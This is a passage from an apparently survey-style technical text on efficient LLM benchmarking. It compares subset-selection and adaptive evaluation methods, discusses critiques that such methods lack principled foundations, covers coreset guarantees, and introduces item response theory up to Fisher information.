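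A later and larger comparison gives little support to selecting items by their wording. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) ranks 66 models on four benchmarks at six subset sizes, with five embedding-based selection methods. Random sampling was the best method or within 0.001 of the best at every size. At the size where all methods did worst, random sampling reached a rank correlation of 0.850, and the five embedding-based methods reached 0.794 to 0.836.

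Xu and colleagues also looked for duplicates between two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and again found that similar wording was a poor guide. When a text search flagged two problems as similar, models passed both or failed both only 38.5% of the time. Filtering the pairs by their solutions' running time and memory use, and then by GPT-4's judgment, cut them from 1,285 to 499 and raised the agreement to 70.9%.

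SubLIME's main limitation, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that finding the best rule for a new benchmark requires running enough models on it first. Saranathan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SubLIME*, try to do this with 5 to 20 models by training a neural network to predict how well any candidate subset will rank models.

1. Describe each item by three measures of its text. "Difficulty" is the Gunning Fog index, "quality" is the Flesch readability score, and "dispersion" is the distance between the item's embedding and the centre of its cluster.
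2. Run 5, 10 or 20 source models on the whole benchmark and add their results.
3. Generate about 9,000 candidate subsets per benchmark, each with 20% of the items, and train the network to predict the Spearman correlation between the subset's ranking and the full one. The network learns from eight benchmarks and Saranathan and colleagues test it on two others, rotating until each of the ten has had its turn.
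4. For a new benchmark, keep the nine candidates whose mix of the three measures is closest to that of the full benchmark, and use the network to pick one.

The Gunning Fog index is 0.4 × (words per sentence + 100 × the share of words with three or more syllables). A ten-word question with one such word therefore scores 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8, regardless of its content. The index measures how hard a question is to read, which may have little to do with how hard it is to answer. On GPQA, Saranathan and colleagues found only weak correlations between the individual measures and the models' performance.

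The table shows the rank correlation for 100 new models on six of the ten benchmarks, given results from ten source models. tinyBenchmarks is the method based on item response theory.

| Benchmark | tinyBenchmarks | Random | SubLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.971 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.964 |
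| MUSR (reasoning over stories) | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.828 |
| GPQA | 0.598 | 0.528 | 0.669 |

SubLIME beat random sampling on six of the ten benchmarks, but the two differed by more than about 0.01 only on MUSR and GPQA. Luck may explain much of the lead even there. Random sampling does not use the source models, so their number should not affect its results. Yet in the experiment with 20 source models, another random draw reached 0.649 on GPQA instead of 0.528, and 0.876 on Winogrande instead of 0.953. SubLIME's lead on MUSR shrank from 0.09 to 0.03 between the two experiments. Saranathan and colleagues conclude that SubLIME achieves a rank correlation of over 98% across the ten benchmarks, but their results with ten source models show this for only six, and the correlation on GPQA never exceeds 0.74.

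With results from all 213 source models, tinyBenchmarks beat a simpler version of SubLIME, without the neural network, on seven of the ten benchmarks. SubLIME's advantage over tinyBenchmarks is therefore limited to new benchmarks that few models have run.

### More items for the models at the top

The number of items needed to test a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A handful is enough to show that a weak model is weak, but telling apart the two best models on a leaderboard may take more items than the benchmark has.

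In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) measured the reliability of HELM's rankings, using the results of 37 models on about 65,000 examples from 16 scenarios, or groups of tasks. They redrew the benchmark 1,000 times, sampling either scenarios or examples with replacement, and compared each new ranking of the models with the original. They defined reliability as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the agreement between the new and original rankings. For example, if the interval for the Kendall correlation ran from 0.85 to 0.97, the reliability would be 0.85.

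The ranking often changed with the choice of scenarios but hardly changed with the choice of examples. Evaluators who want to save money are therefore better off dropping examples and keeping all the scenarios. With a tenth of the examples, the ranking was almost the same as the full one, and with 1/400 of them the models still fell into the same small groups. Models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places even with all the examples. For models two places apart, a quarter of the examples brought the average error rate below 5%, and for models further apart, a hundredth or less gave reliable results.

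Perlitz and colleagues turned these findings into an algorithm, Flash-HELM, which HELM's software now includes. It first runs a new model on a few examples to get a rough idea of its rank, then runs it on more only if it appears to belong near the top. The examples are an ordinary sample, and the model's results affect only how many of them it runs. Perlitz and colleagues report that this cuts computation by a factor of up to 200 with minor deviations from the original ranking.

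The "up to" figure applies to models that stop early, and the total saving is smaller. Suppose that 80 of 100 models stop after 0.5% of the examples, a saving of 200 times, and that the other 20 run a quarter of the benchmark. On average, the models then run 5.4% of the benchmark, a total saving of about 18 times. The saving in money is probably smaller still, since the strongest models also tend to cost the most per example. A strong model with an unlucky first sample might also stop too soon. With 50 items in the first stage and a true score of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, which can move a model many places on a crowded leaderboard. Formal stopping rules from the theory of random sampling control how often this happens.

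### Choosing each item after the last answer

In machine learning, *active learning* means choosing which data point to label next by how much it would improve a predictive model. *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to choosing which prompt to run next on a language model. Adaptive tests for students choose the next question by its Fisher information, which is calculated using item response theory, but Li and colleagues train a neural network to choose the next prompt.

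The method needs a response matrix and has two trained parts. The first is a predictor that fills in the results the evaluator has not paid for. A network called a *neural process*, which works with embeddings of the prompts, takes any set of prompts with known scores and returns a probability distribution over the scores on the other prompts. To train it, Li and colleagues take two random, non-overlapping parts of each source model's results and teach the network to predict one from the other. The network condenses the known results into a short list of numbers, *z*, which acts as a profile of the model's strengths:

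*p*(unseen | seen) = ∫ *p*(*z* | seen) *p*(unseen | *z*, seen) d*z*.

The second part is a policy that picks the next prompt based on the prompts run so far and their scores. Li and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward for each pick is the resulting drop in the predictor's average squared error on the prompts not yet run. Computing this reward requires the full results, which exist for the source models. For a new model, the trained policy picks prompts without computing rewards.

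Evaluating a new model then consists of these steps:

1. The policy picks a prompt, given the results so far.
2. The evaluator runs the model on that prompt and marks the answer.
3. The evaluator repeats both steps until the budget runs out.
4. The predictor fills in the remaining scores, and the estimate averages real and predicted scores together.

A standard active learning rule is to run the prompt whose result the predictor is least certain about. On MMLU with 100 prompts, this gave an estimation gap of 5.0 points, against 1.8 for random prompts with the same predictor. Li and colleagues explain that such rules do not explore enough of the benchmark.

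Their own policy also needed changes to beat random selection on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With a reward only at the end of the run, its gap was 3.3 points, against 2.2 for random selection. Giving it the predictor's current estimates and uncertainties reduced the gap to 2.9, and adding a reward after every step reduced it to 1.8.

They tested the method on five benchmarks. For the Open LLM Leaderboard and MMLU, they collected results for 2,084 models, trained on 1,000 of them and tested on the most recent ones. For HELM-Lite, they had 33 models and trained on 23. For AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, they had 130 models and trained on 70% of them. From Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, they used 80 prompts and comparisons among six models.

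The table gives the estimation gap in points. The clustering column shows the best of three fixed subsets, each built by grouping the prompts on one of embeddings, past scores or item response theory parameters. An evaluator would not know in advance which was best.

| Benchmark | Prompts run | Random, plain average | Random + predictor | Best clustering + predictor | Policy + predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
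| AlpacaEval | 100 of 805 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 of 13,021 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 of 28,659 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 100 of 14,042 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 of 80 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

The policy has the smallest gap on every benchmark, but most of the improvement comes from the predictor. On MMLU, adding the predictor to a random sample reduces error by 2.4 points, and choosing the prompts adaptively reduces it by another 0.5. The proportions are similar on HELM-Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* also reports that existing methods improve greatly when kernel ridge regression, a standard technique, makes the final prediction. On MMLU, a fixed subset chosen by clustering prompts by past scores came within 0.1 points of the policy.

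On Chatbot Arena, the predictor makes a random sample less accurate. With one of the six models held out, it had only ten pairs of models to learn from. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a plain average does much better than the table suggests when the random sample represents each of the six datasets equally. Its gap was then 2.3 points, only 0.5 more than the policy's. By the square-root rule, such a sample would need about 330 prompts to match the gap the policy reached with 200.

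On MMLU, random sampling with a plain average would need about 1,000 prompts to match what the policy achieves with 100. Li and colleagues report savings in evaluation costs that sometimes exceed 90%.

Estimating the benchmark score from the policy's prompts requires the predictor. A plain average of the policy's 100 MMLU prompts was off by 5.0 points, worse than a random sample's 4.2, and the plain average also did worse than a random sample on the other four benchmarks. The policy picks prompts that help predict results on the others, so they are not a representative sample of the benchmark.

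Li and colleagues also tested each method's prompts with each method's predictor, using their own method and tinyBenchmarks. Their neural process did better than item response theory on both sets of prompts on all three benchmarks they tried. They write that their prompts were also better with either predictor, but on MMLU that is true only with their own predictor. With item response theory, the gap was 2.8 points for their prompts and 2.2 for those from tinyBenchmarks. The policy may therefore have learned which prompts suit its own predictor rather than which are informative in general.

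Li and colleagues also tested the policy on unfamiliar kinds of models, training it on proprietary models and testing it on open ones, then doing the reverse on another benchmark. Fixed subsets based on past scores did badly. The policy still did best, but it needed more prompts than before to reach the same accuracy.

In the other experiment, Li and colleagues tested the cold start by hiding all results on 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects during training. A subset based on past scores can never include a prompt from those subjects. They therefore also trained the predictor on its own high-confidence predictions for the new prompts, and changed the policy to output a vector instead of learning a separate preference for each prompt. The policy is most likely to choose the prompts whose representations best match that vector, so it can pick a prompt that no model has ever run.

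The policy again had the smallest gap, though it was larger than with full results. This is a mild form of cold start, because the 15 subjects consist of multiple-choice questions in the same format as the other 42, for which the predictor had the results of 1,000 models. For a new agent benchmark, the predictor would have no results from similar tasks.

### Two cheaper ways to fit the subset to the model

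TailoredBench, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, adapts only once. It needs no trained policy and no neural network.

The target model first runs ten probe items, chosen by k-medoids clustering on the source models' results. The method keeps the source models whose results on those ten items are most similar to the target's. It then clusters the benchmark again using only these models' results, with the ten probe items fixed as representatives, and adds new representatives until the subset has 20 to 40 items.

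The recovery rule adjusts for items that are harder or easier than their representative. If the similar source models average *a* on the representative and *b* on another item in its cluster, and the target scored *c* on the representative, the prediction for the other item is

(*c* + 0.5) × (*b* + 0.5)/(*a* + 0.5) − 0.5.

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, a target that got the representative right has a predicted score of 0.77 on the harder item, which is sensible. If the target got the representative wrong, the prediction is −0.08, which is not a possible score. Yuan and colleagues add the 0.5 to avoid dividing by zero, and the formula does not come from any model of how answers arise.

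Yet it works well in their tests on five benchmarks, with 99 to 153 models each. The gaps below are in points, and the baseline is whichever was best of random sampling, Anchor Points and a version of tinyBenchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best baseline, 20 items | TailoredBench, 20 items | Best baseline, 40 items | TailoredBench, 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| HellaSwag | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
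| GSM8K | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Winogrande | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| POPE (false claims about images) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Across all settings, the gap was on average 31.4% smaller than the best baseline's. The subsets are so small that, for a model with a true score of 70%, a random sample of 20 items is typically off by about 8 points. The advantage shrinks on most of the benchmarks as the subset grows, and on POPE it disappears at 40 items. Yuan and colleagues split the models into source and target groups at random, so they tested only interpolation. Finding similar models would be harder for a new flagship model.

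In *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) adapt a method used to recommend films or products, which guesses what a new customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. They treat models as the customers and benchmark items as the products.

The method starts with the items on which past models disagree most. For items marked right or wrong, its measure of disagreement is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of past models that got the item right. This is 0.25 when half got it right and 0.09 when 90% did. After the target model answers this first batch, the method finds the past models with the most similar results and rescores the remaining items, also counting how much those similar models disagree. It adds the highest-scoring items, finds similar models again, and repeats these steps until the subset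 reaches the chosen size.

These items are neither very easy nor very hard, so their plain average would estimate the full score poorly. The recovery rule therefore predicts the result on every item left out. If past models hardly disagree on an item, the prediction is their average result. If the item closely resembles items that the target has run, the prediction is the target's average result on the three most similar. Otherwise, it is the average result of the similar source models. The method also builds synthetic items from related tasks, because the subset for a single task can be very small.

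Zhong and colleagues wanted a score for each task as well as for the whole benchmark, which is harder because each task has few questions. A tenth of an average MMLU subject is about 25 questions, and a random sample of that size typically misses a true score of 70% by about 7 points. They divided 395 models by release date, used the oldest three quarters as source models, and tested subsets of 10% to 50% of the questions. Their method had the smallest gap between estimated and true scores on both MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard. A simple baseline that clusters questions by past results and runs one representative from each cluster came second, which surprised them.

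The rule for items on which past models agree is risky when the target model is much stronger than those models, for the same reason that the formula in the invented six-item benchmark is risky. Splitting the models by release date tests this risk only to the extent that the newer models are better than the older ones.

### What adapting costs

An evaluator can run a fixed subset all at once, but adaptive methods have to wait for results before choosing more items, which causes long delays when each item is slow. Suppose 100 agent tasks take 20 minutes each and there are enough machines to run them all in parallel. A fixed subset then takes 20 minutes, a two-stage method like TailoredBench takes 40 minutes, and choosing one task at a time takes more than 33 hours. Choosing ten at a time would cut this to a little over three hours, but tasks in the same batch could not be chosen using each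 other's results.

The computation for choosing items is a smaller concern. For one model on MMLU with 10% of the questions, Zhong and colleagues' method took about 25 seconds to select items and predict the rest, which is little compared with 1,400 model calls. Some of the rules that Li and colleagues tried were much slower. One evaluates every remaining prompt before each choice, which made it too slow to run on their three largest benchmarks.

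Adaptive methods also give different models different tests, which makes the models harder to compare. When two models run the same items, an unusually hard item lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Suppose both models have a true score of 70% and their results on an item have a correlation of 0.5. If they share *n* random items, the variance of the difference is (0.21 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.21)/*n* = 0.21/*n*. If each model gets a separate random set of *n* items, the variance is 0.42/*n*, so the evaluator needs twice as many items per model for the same precision.

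Li and colleagues answer that their scores remain comparable because every estimate covers the whole benchmark, using predictions for the questions a model wasn't given. But the comparison depends on the predictor being equally accurate for both models. If its errors are larger for one family of models, that family may move up or down the ranking even if its answers are no better or worse. Disputes over such results are also harder to settle, because the two models may have answered few of the same questions that could be checked by hand.

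Different test paths also make results harder to reproduce. A model that answers the same question differently between runs may receive different items the second time, and even a small change to the predictor can alter the path. The results are less useful as source data for later methods because each new row of the response matrix has gaps that depend on how the model answered.

The standard formula for a random sample's uncertainty does not apply when a policy picks items based on earlier answers. None of the five methods provides a confidence interval guaranteed to contain the full score at a stated rate. An adaptive method can provide one only if it keeps some randomness in its selection and corrects for it with weights, as active testing and Wu and colleagues' Factorized Active Querying do.

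## The criticism that these methods have no principled basis

In October 2025, Liao and colleagues criticised coresets, adaptive sampling and active learning together in one sentence. They granted that these methods reach reasonable quality in experiments, but described them as "typically derived from experimental observations or heuristics, lacking a principled methodological foundation". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but has not been proven to always work.

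Liao and colleagues make this criticism in one sentence of their related-work passage and do not explain it further. Their paper proposes an alternative method based on item response theory. They name four papers: Xu and colleagues and Saranathan and colleagues for adaptive sampling, Vivek and colleagues for coresets, and Li and colleagues for active learning. They list Perlitz and colleagues' work just before, so the criticism may also cover Flash-HELM, although that method runs ordinary samples of items. Their experiments do not test the criticism, because they compare their method with simple averages and two earlier methods from item response theory, but with none of the four they name.

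The closest they come to an argument is in their introduction, where they warn that average scores on random subsets are unreliable for comparing models because differences in item difficulty may distort the comparison. A weak model given an easy subset can outscore a strong model given a hard one, but an evaluator can avoid this by giving both models the same items. Even when the models get separate random subsets, differences in difficulty favour neither model on average, and the usual standard error already accounts for them. The warning also applies to plain random sampling, so it can't be what sets the three families apart.

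Two other groups have made narrower complaints. In *Cer-Eval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model until a confidence interval is narrow enough, and object that earlier ways of picking representative subsets "lack formal guarantees on their evaluation results". Wu and colleagues look at six earlier papers on estimating scores from fewer questions and find only one estimator, a simple one from Zhang and colleagues, with a guarantee that holds without assumptions about how language models answer.

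These critics disagree with each other. Both of the later complaints include tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory, the foundation that Liao and colleagues recommend. Liao and colleagues also count Li and colleagues' active learning method among those without a foundation, while Wu and colleagues object that it assumes a probabilistic model of right and wrong answers, a much stronger assumption than any they make themselves.

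### Four meanings of "principled"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "principled". People might call a method principled because its designers state exactly what they want to estimate, have a statistical model of how right and wrong answers arise, can prove a limit on the error for a new model, or derive their rule for choosing items from an explicit criterion rather than trial and error.

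A method can have any of these without the others. The random-sample mean involves no model of how answers arise, yet it has an exact formula for its typical error. Item response theory models answers in detail, but its error estimates are correct only if that model is correct.

Finding the best subset is hard even when the target is precise. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines the problem as finding the *k* items whose score best reconstructs the full score, and notes that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 items from 1,000. Heuristics are therefore hard to avoid, and researchers use ones such as clustering or adding one item at a time. Even an exact solution wouldn't satisfy the critics, because the best subset for the known models may be a bad one for the next. In the invented six-item benchmark, the formula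 gave the exact score for all four source models but was 17 points too low for the fifth.

The table applies the four meanings to one method from each family that Liao and colleagues named: Anchor Points for coresets, the 2024 version of SubLIME for adaptive sampling, and Li and colleagues' policy for active learning.

| | Anchor Points | SubLIME (2024) | Li and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
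| Stated target | Yes: rank models as the full benchmark does | Loosely: keep the ranking and the spread of scores, with a correlation of about 0.9 | Yes: predict the results on every item not run |
| Model of how answers arise | Partly: a straight-line relation between items, observed but not explained | No | Yes: a probability distribution over all results |
| Proven limit on the error for a new model | No | No | No |
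| Selection rule derived from a criterion | Yes, but the criterion is not the ranking error | Only for choosing among nine ready-made rules | Yes: the policy learns to reduce prediction error |

Anchor Points has an explicit criterion, the total distance between items and their representatives, and a standard algorithm for reducing it. But it has no theorem linking this distance to the accuracy of the ranking. The link rests on the observation that, across many models, the log-odds on one item are roughly a linear function of the log-odds on another. Vivek and colleagues compare this with "accuracy on the line", the finding by Miller and colleagues (2021) that models' accuracy on familiar data linearly predicts their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and say that classical theory does not explain that finding. It is therefore fair to say that Anchor Points is based on "experimental observations".

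The criticism applies best to SubLIME. Xu and colleagues justify it by analogy with the International Mathematical Olympiad, which identifies top talents with only six problems. Their nine sampling rules do not follow from any stated criterion, and they use past results only to choose among the nine. The 2025 version has a trained network, but its inputs were chosen on similarly weak grounds. For each property they wanted to describe, Saranathan and colleagues compared several measures and kept the one whose values came closest to a normal distribution, which is how they chose the Gunning Fog index to measure difficulty. Whether a measure is normally distributed has no obvious bearing on whether a subset will rank models correctly.

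This criticism applies least to Li and colleagues' method, which builds on a good deal of formal theory. They treat a model's results as one draw from a stochastic process, a probability distribution over complete sets of results. Such a distribution is coherent only if the order of the prompts makes no difference and leaving some prompts out does not change the distribution for the rest. Their network meets the first condition by design, but it meets the second only if its internal approximation is exact. They try to get close to this by training on results from many different models.

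To select prompts, they start from a stated objective, which is to find the prompts whose results make the remaining results most predictable. Nobody can optimise this directly because it depends on results the evaluator doesn't have yet, so they derive substitutes. One is to run the prompt with the highest entropy, the one whose result the predictor is least sure of. Another is to run the prompt expected to reveal most about *z*, the network's profile of the model. Entropy has a long record in active learning, yet the entropy rule did much worse on MMLU than picking prompts at random, so deriving a rule from an established criterion evidently does not make it accurate.

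The critics are right that none of the three methods has a proven limit on its error for a new model. But Liao and colleagues' own proposal falls short on some of the four counts too. It has the statistical model that SubLIME lacks, but it has no selection rule of its own, because they draw the subsets in their stability tests at random. Its intervals are also only as reliable as its statistical model.

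Researchers in this field use "principled" so loosely that the label does little to resolve the dispute. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao call their own way of building a coreset "more principled" than trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best one. A few pages later, they apply the same phrase to Anchor Points and a version of tinyBenchmarks, which their method tends to outperform. Their method selects items that share much information with the full score and little with each other. This criterion comes from information theory, but they chose to divide by the overlap between items rather than subtract it because division worked better in experiments.

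Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEval*, make almost the same complaint as Liao and colleagues. They write that heuristic methods can't guarantee that a smaller benchmark will still distinguish strong models from weak ones. They fit a statistical model, describe every item by its fitted parameters, group the items with k-means and run one item from each group. They call this selection principled because the descriptions are short and interpretable, but the grouping step is much like the one in Anchor Points. Their simpler estimate is a plain average over the chosen items that ignores group size. Their better estimate mixes this average with the statistical model's predictions, in proportions set by what they call a heuristic.

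### What a coreset guarantees in geometry

The word "coreset" has a similar history. It comes from computational geometry, and Yao and colleagues note that researchers have often studied coresets as a way to select training data. Benchmark researchers adopted the name and some of the algorithms, but not the proof that the error is bounded.

Let *P* be a large set of points and let *Q* be a query, for example a set of *k* centres. The cost of *Q* is the sum of the squared distances from each point in *P* to its nearest centre. A smaller set *C* of weighted points is an ε-coreset if, for every possible *Q*,

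(1 − ε) × cost(*P*, *Q*) ≤ cost(*C*, *Q*) ≤ (1 + ε) × cost(*P*, *Q*).

With ε = 0.05, the cost computed from the summary is within 5% of the true cost for any choice of centres, so whoever builds the summary doesn't need to know which centres will be used later.

For example, the numbers 1, 3, 3 and 9 can be summarised by 1 and 7, each counted twice, without changing the cost for any single centre *q*. At *q* = 0, the original numbers give 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, and the summary gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 49 = 100. At *q* = 10, both give 180. The cost always equals *N*(*q* − μ)² + *N*σ², where *N* is the number of points, μ their mean and σ their standard deviation. The summary has the same mean (4) and standard deviation (3) as the original, so the costs match. Two numbers could replace a million in the same way. With several centres the match is no longer exact, but some constructions keep the error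 within a chosen ε for every set of centres.

Pan and colleagues state their goal in this same form, with language models in place of the centres. They ask for a subset and a recovery rule that come close to the full score "for any unseen model". But the geometric guarantee exists because a formula relates the distances from one centre to all the points. Once *q* is known, its distance to every number in the set is also known. No comparable formula relates a model's answer on one question to its answer on another. With 1,000 items marked right or wrong, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of results, and without further assumptions a new model could produce any of them.

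### The worst case for a fixed subset

The following example, which does not come from the critics' papers, shows how large the error can get. Suppose that an evaluator always runs the same 50 items of a 1,000-item benchmark, and that two models both solve the same 30 of them. If one model fails all the remaining 950 items and the second solves them all, their full scores are 3% and 98%.

The evaluator sees identical results for the two models, so any recovery rule gives both the same estimate. The best compromise is 50.5%, which is 47.5 points wrong for each, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. A response matrix doesn't help, because it is the same matrix for both models. With *n* fixed items out of *N*, the two full scores can differ by 1 − *n*/*N*, so the recovery rule must miss at least one of them by

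(1 − *n*/*N*)/2

or more. Doubling the subset to 100 items lowers this only from 47.5 to 45 points.

Choosing items adaptively does not remove the problem. If a method always picks the same next item after the same answers, two models that answer each selected item the same way will receive the same 50 items, but they can still differ on all the rest.

Random selection does remove it. A single right-or-wrong result has its largest variance, 0.25, when the true score is 50%. For 50 random items, the standard error is therefore at most √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points, and at most 6.9 points if the evaluator draws them from 1,000 items without repeats. This limit holds for every possible model. For the two models in the example, the standard error is only about 2 points.

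If the subset is fixed before the model is finished, a model can do well on it and badly on everything else, and a developer can even build such a model on purpose. If the evaluator draws the items after the model is finished, the model can't have been adapted to them. This protection is lost once the evaluator publishes the draw and uses it again, because a developer could then train on those 50 items. A model that gets all 50 right and 40% of the others would score 100% on the sample but 43% on the full benchmark.

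Guarantees that hold for every model can also be too weak to use. Wu and colleagues choose questions adaptively but keep some randomness, and they prove that their intervals have approximately the right coverage when the number of questions is large. They also worked out a simple interval that is valid at any sample size, using the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can drift. With 1,200 questions, it would extend 157 points on either side of the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100. For an ordinary random sample of 1,200 questions, the same kind of inequality gives about 3.9 points on either side. Wu and colleagues think sharper bounds may be possible, and they check the coverage of their own intervals by experiment instead.

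### Judging a method by its results

One reply to the worst case is that no real model solves exactly the items outside the subset. For 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the formula gives a worst-case error of at least 49.6 points, but Li and colleagues' policy had an average gap of 1.3 points.

Real results are far more regular than the worst case. If every model's results were a weighted mix of the same few patterns, its results on as many well-chosen items as there are patterns would determine the rest, just as two points determine a straight line. Vivek and colleagues found something close to this, since a few patterns were enough to reproduce their models' confidences on each task. This explains well why small subsets work at all, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work for a new model, because the patterns come from models already in the matrix. Vivek and colleagues also found that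 relations between items that held among BERT-type models did not carry over well to other families.

Wang, Li and colleagues criticise subset methods but offer some similar conditional support for clustering. They argue that if a model's score changes continuously from one item to similar ones, its result on one item is enough to approximate its results on close neighbours. This assumption is reasonable for graded scores, but right-or-wrong marking undermines it, just as it undermined the coverage bound for coresets.

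Advocates of these methods can also argue that a prediction does not need a theory if it keeps coming true. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, turns a record of past errors into a guarantee about new predictions. Suppose a team fixes its subset and recovery rule, tests them on 99 models it has held back, and lists the 99 errors by size. If the new model is like a random draw from the same pool, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere in the combined list of 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. If the fifth-largest of the 99 errors was 4 points, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that its estimate for the new model is within 4 points of the full score. This guarantee requires no theory of how models answer questions, and it applies equally to Anchor Points, SubLIME or any other fixed procedure.

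The condition about the pool is the weak point, because it rules out extrapolation to a new model stronger than everything on last year's leaderboard. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao warn against using their coresets on models much stronger or weaker than the source models, since such a model may pass every question in the subset or fail every one. In their tests, the method tended to underestimate the scores of the best models and overestimate those of the worst.

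The 95% based on a record of past errors also applies to the pool of models as a whole, whereas the 95% from a random sample applies to each model separately, over repeated draws of the items. If the method goes wrong mainly for one developer's models, and these make up only a few per cent of the pool, the 95% can be correct for the pool while nearly every estimate for that developer's models is outside the stated range.

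## Item response theory as the foundation

Two models can agree on 50 items and differ on the other 950 only if answers to different items are unrelated. Item response theory (IRT) relates the answers through the model's ability and the items' difficulty, so a model that solves hard items will very probably solve easy ones too. Exam designers have long used IRT for tests such as the SAT and the GRE. Liao and colleagues see it as the foundation that subset methods lack.

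### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty *b*, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

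The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* *a* for each item, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P(right) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit below an item's difficulty has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above has a 73% chance. With *a* = 2, the chances are 12% and 88%, so the item separates weak models from strong ones more sharply. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, since a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

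Item response models are attractive mainly because they can compare test-takers who answered different questions. Suppose language model X gets 80% of 50 easy items (difficulty −1) right, and language model Y gets 60% of 50 hard items (difficulty 1) right. X has the higher average, but under the Rasch model X's ability is −1 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.39 and Y's is 1 + ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.41. On a full benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of item, X should score about 58% and Y about 76%.

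An evaluator who can run both models on the same items does not need this correction. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases where that is impractical. Hospitals can't share patient data, so each tests models on its own records, and security testers adjust the difficulty of their attacks to each model. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) reports simulations in which plain averages ranked systems badly when the systems answered different items and the items varied a lot in difficulty.

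The correction needs difficulties on a common scale, though, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If two hospitals have no models or items in common, nobody can tell whether the first has easier items or better models, so some models have to run at both hospitals.

### Calibration and scoring

An evaluator applies the theory in two stages. The first, *calibration*, estimates all the abilities and item parameters together from a response matrix. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) start from rough values, find the abilities that best fit the results with the item parameters held fixed, then find the item parameters that best fit with the abilities held fixed, and repeat until the values settle. They also set the zero point and unit of the scale, which the data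 do not determine.

*Scoring* places a new model on this scale. The evaluator keeps the item parameters fixed, runs the model on some items and looks for the ability that makes its results most likely. Under the Rasch model this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. If a model answers items of difficulty −2, 1 and 3 and gets two right, its ability is the θ that solves

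σ(θ + 2) + σ(θ − 1) + σ(θ − 3) = 2,

which is about 2.04. It makes no difference which two it got right. So when all models run the same items, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their average scores do. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, Truong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ability and average score, and identical rankings.

The two-parameter model can rank language models with the same score differently because it gives more weight to items with high discrimination. Suppose two items have difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5. A language model that gets only the first right has an ability of about 0.86, while one that gets only the second right has an ability of about −0.86, although both score 50%. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, objects that evaluators who use IRT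 adopt a different notion of capability, usually without saying so. This matters a good deal if the leaderboard reports abilities, but less if the evaluator only uses them to predict the full score.

### Fisher information

IRT can also guide the choice of items. The *Fisher information* of an item measures how much its answer is expected to reveal about a model's ability. Under the two-parameter model it is

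*I*(θ) = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that a model of ability θ gets the item right. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

The table shows this calculation for a model of ability 1 and three kinds of item, all with a discrimination of 1. The last column gives the number of items of each kind needed to reduce the standard error to 0.3.

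| Item difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 246 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 106 |

An easy item provides little information about a model that will almost certainly get it right. An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and doubling the discrimination of such an item makes it four times as informative.

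*Computerized adaptive testing*, which exam boards use for human candidates, follows directly from this:

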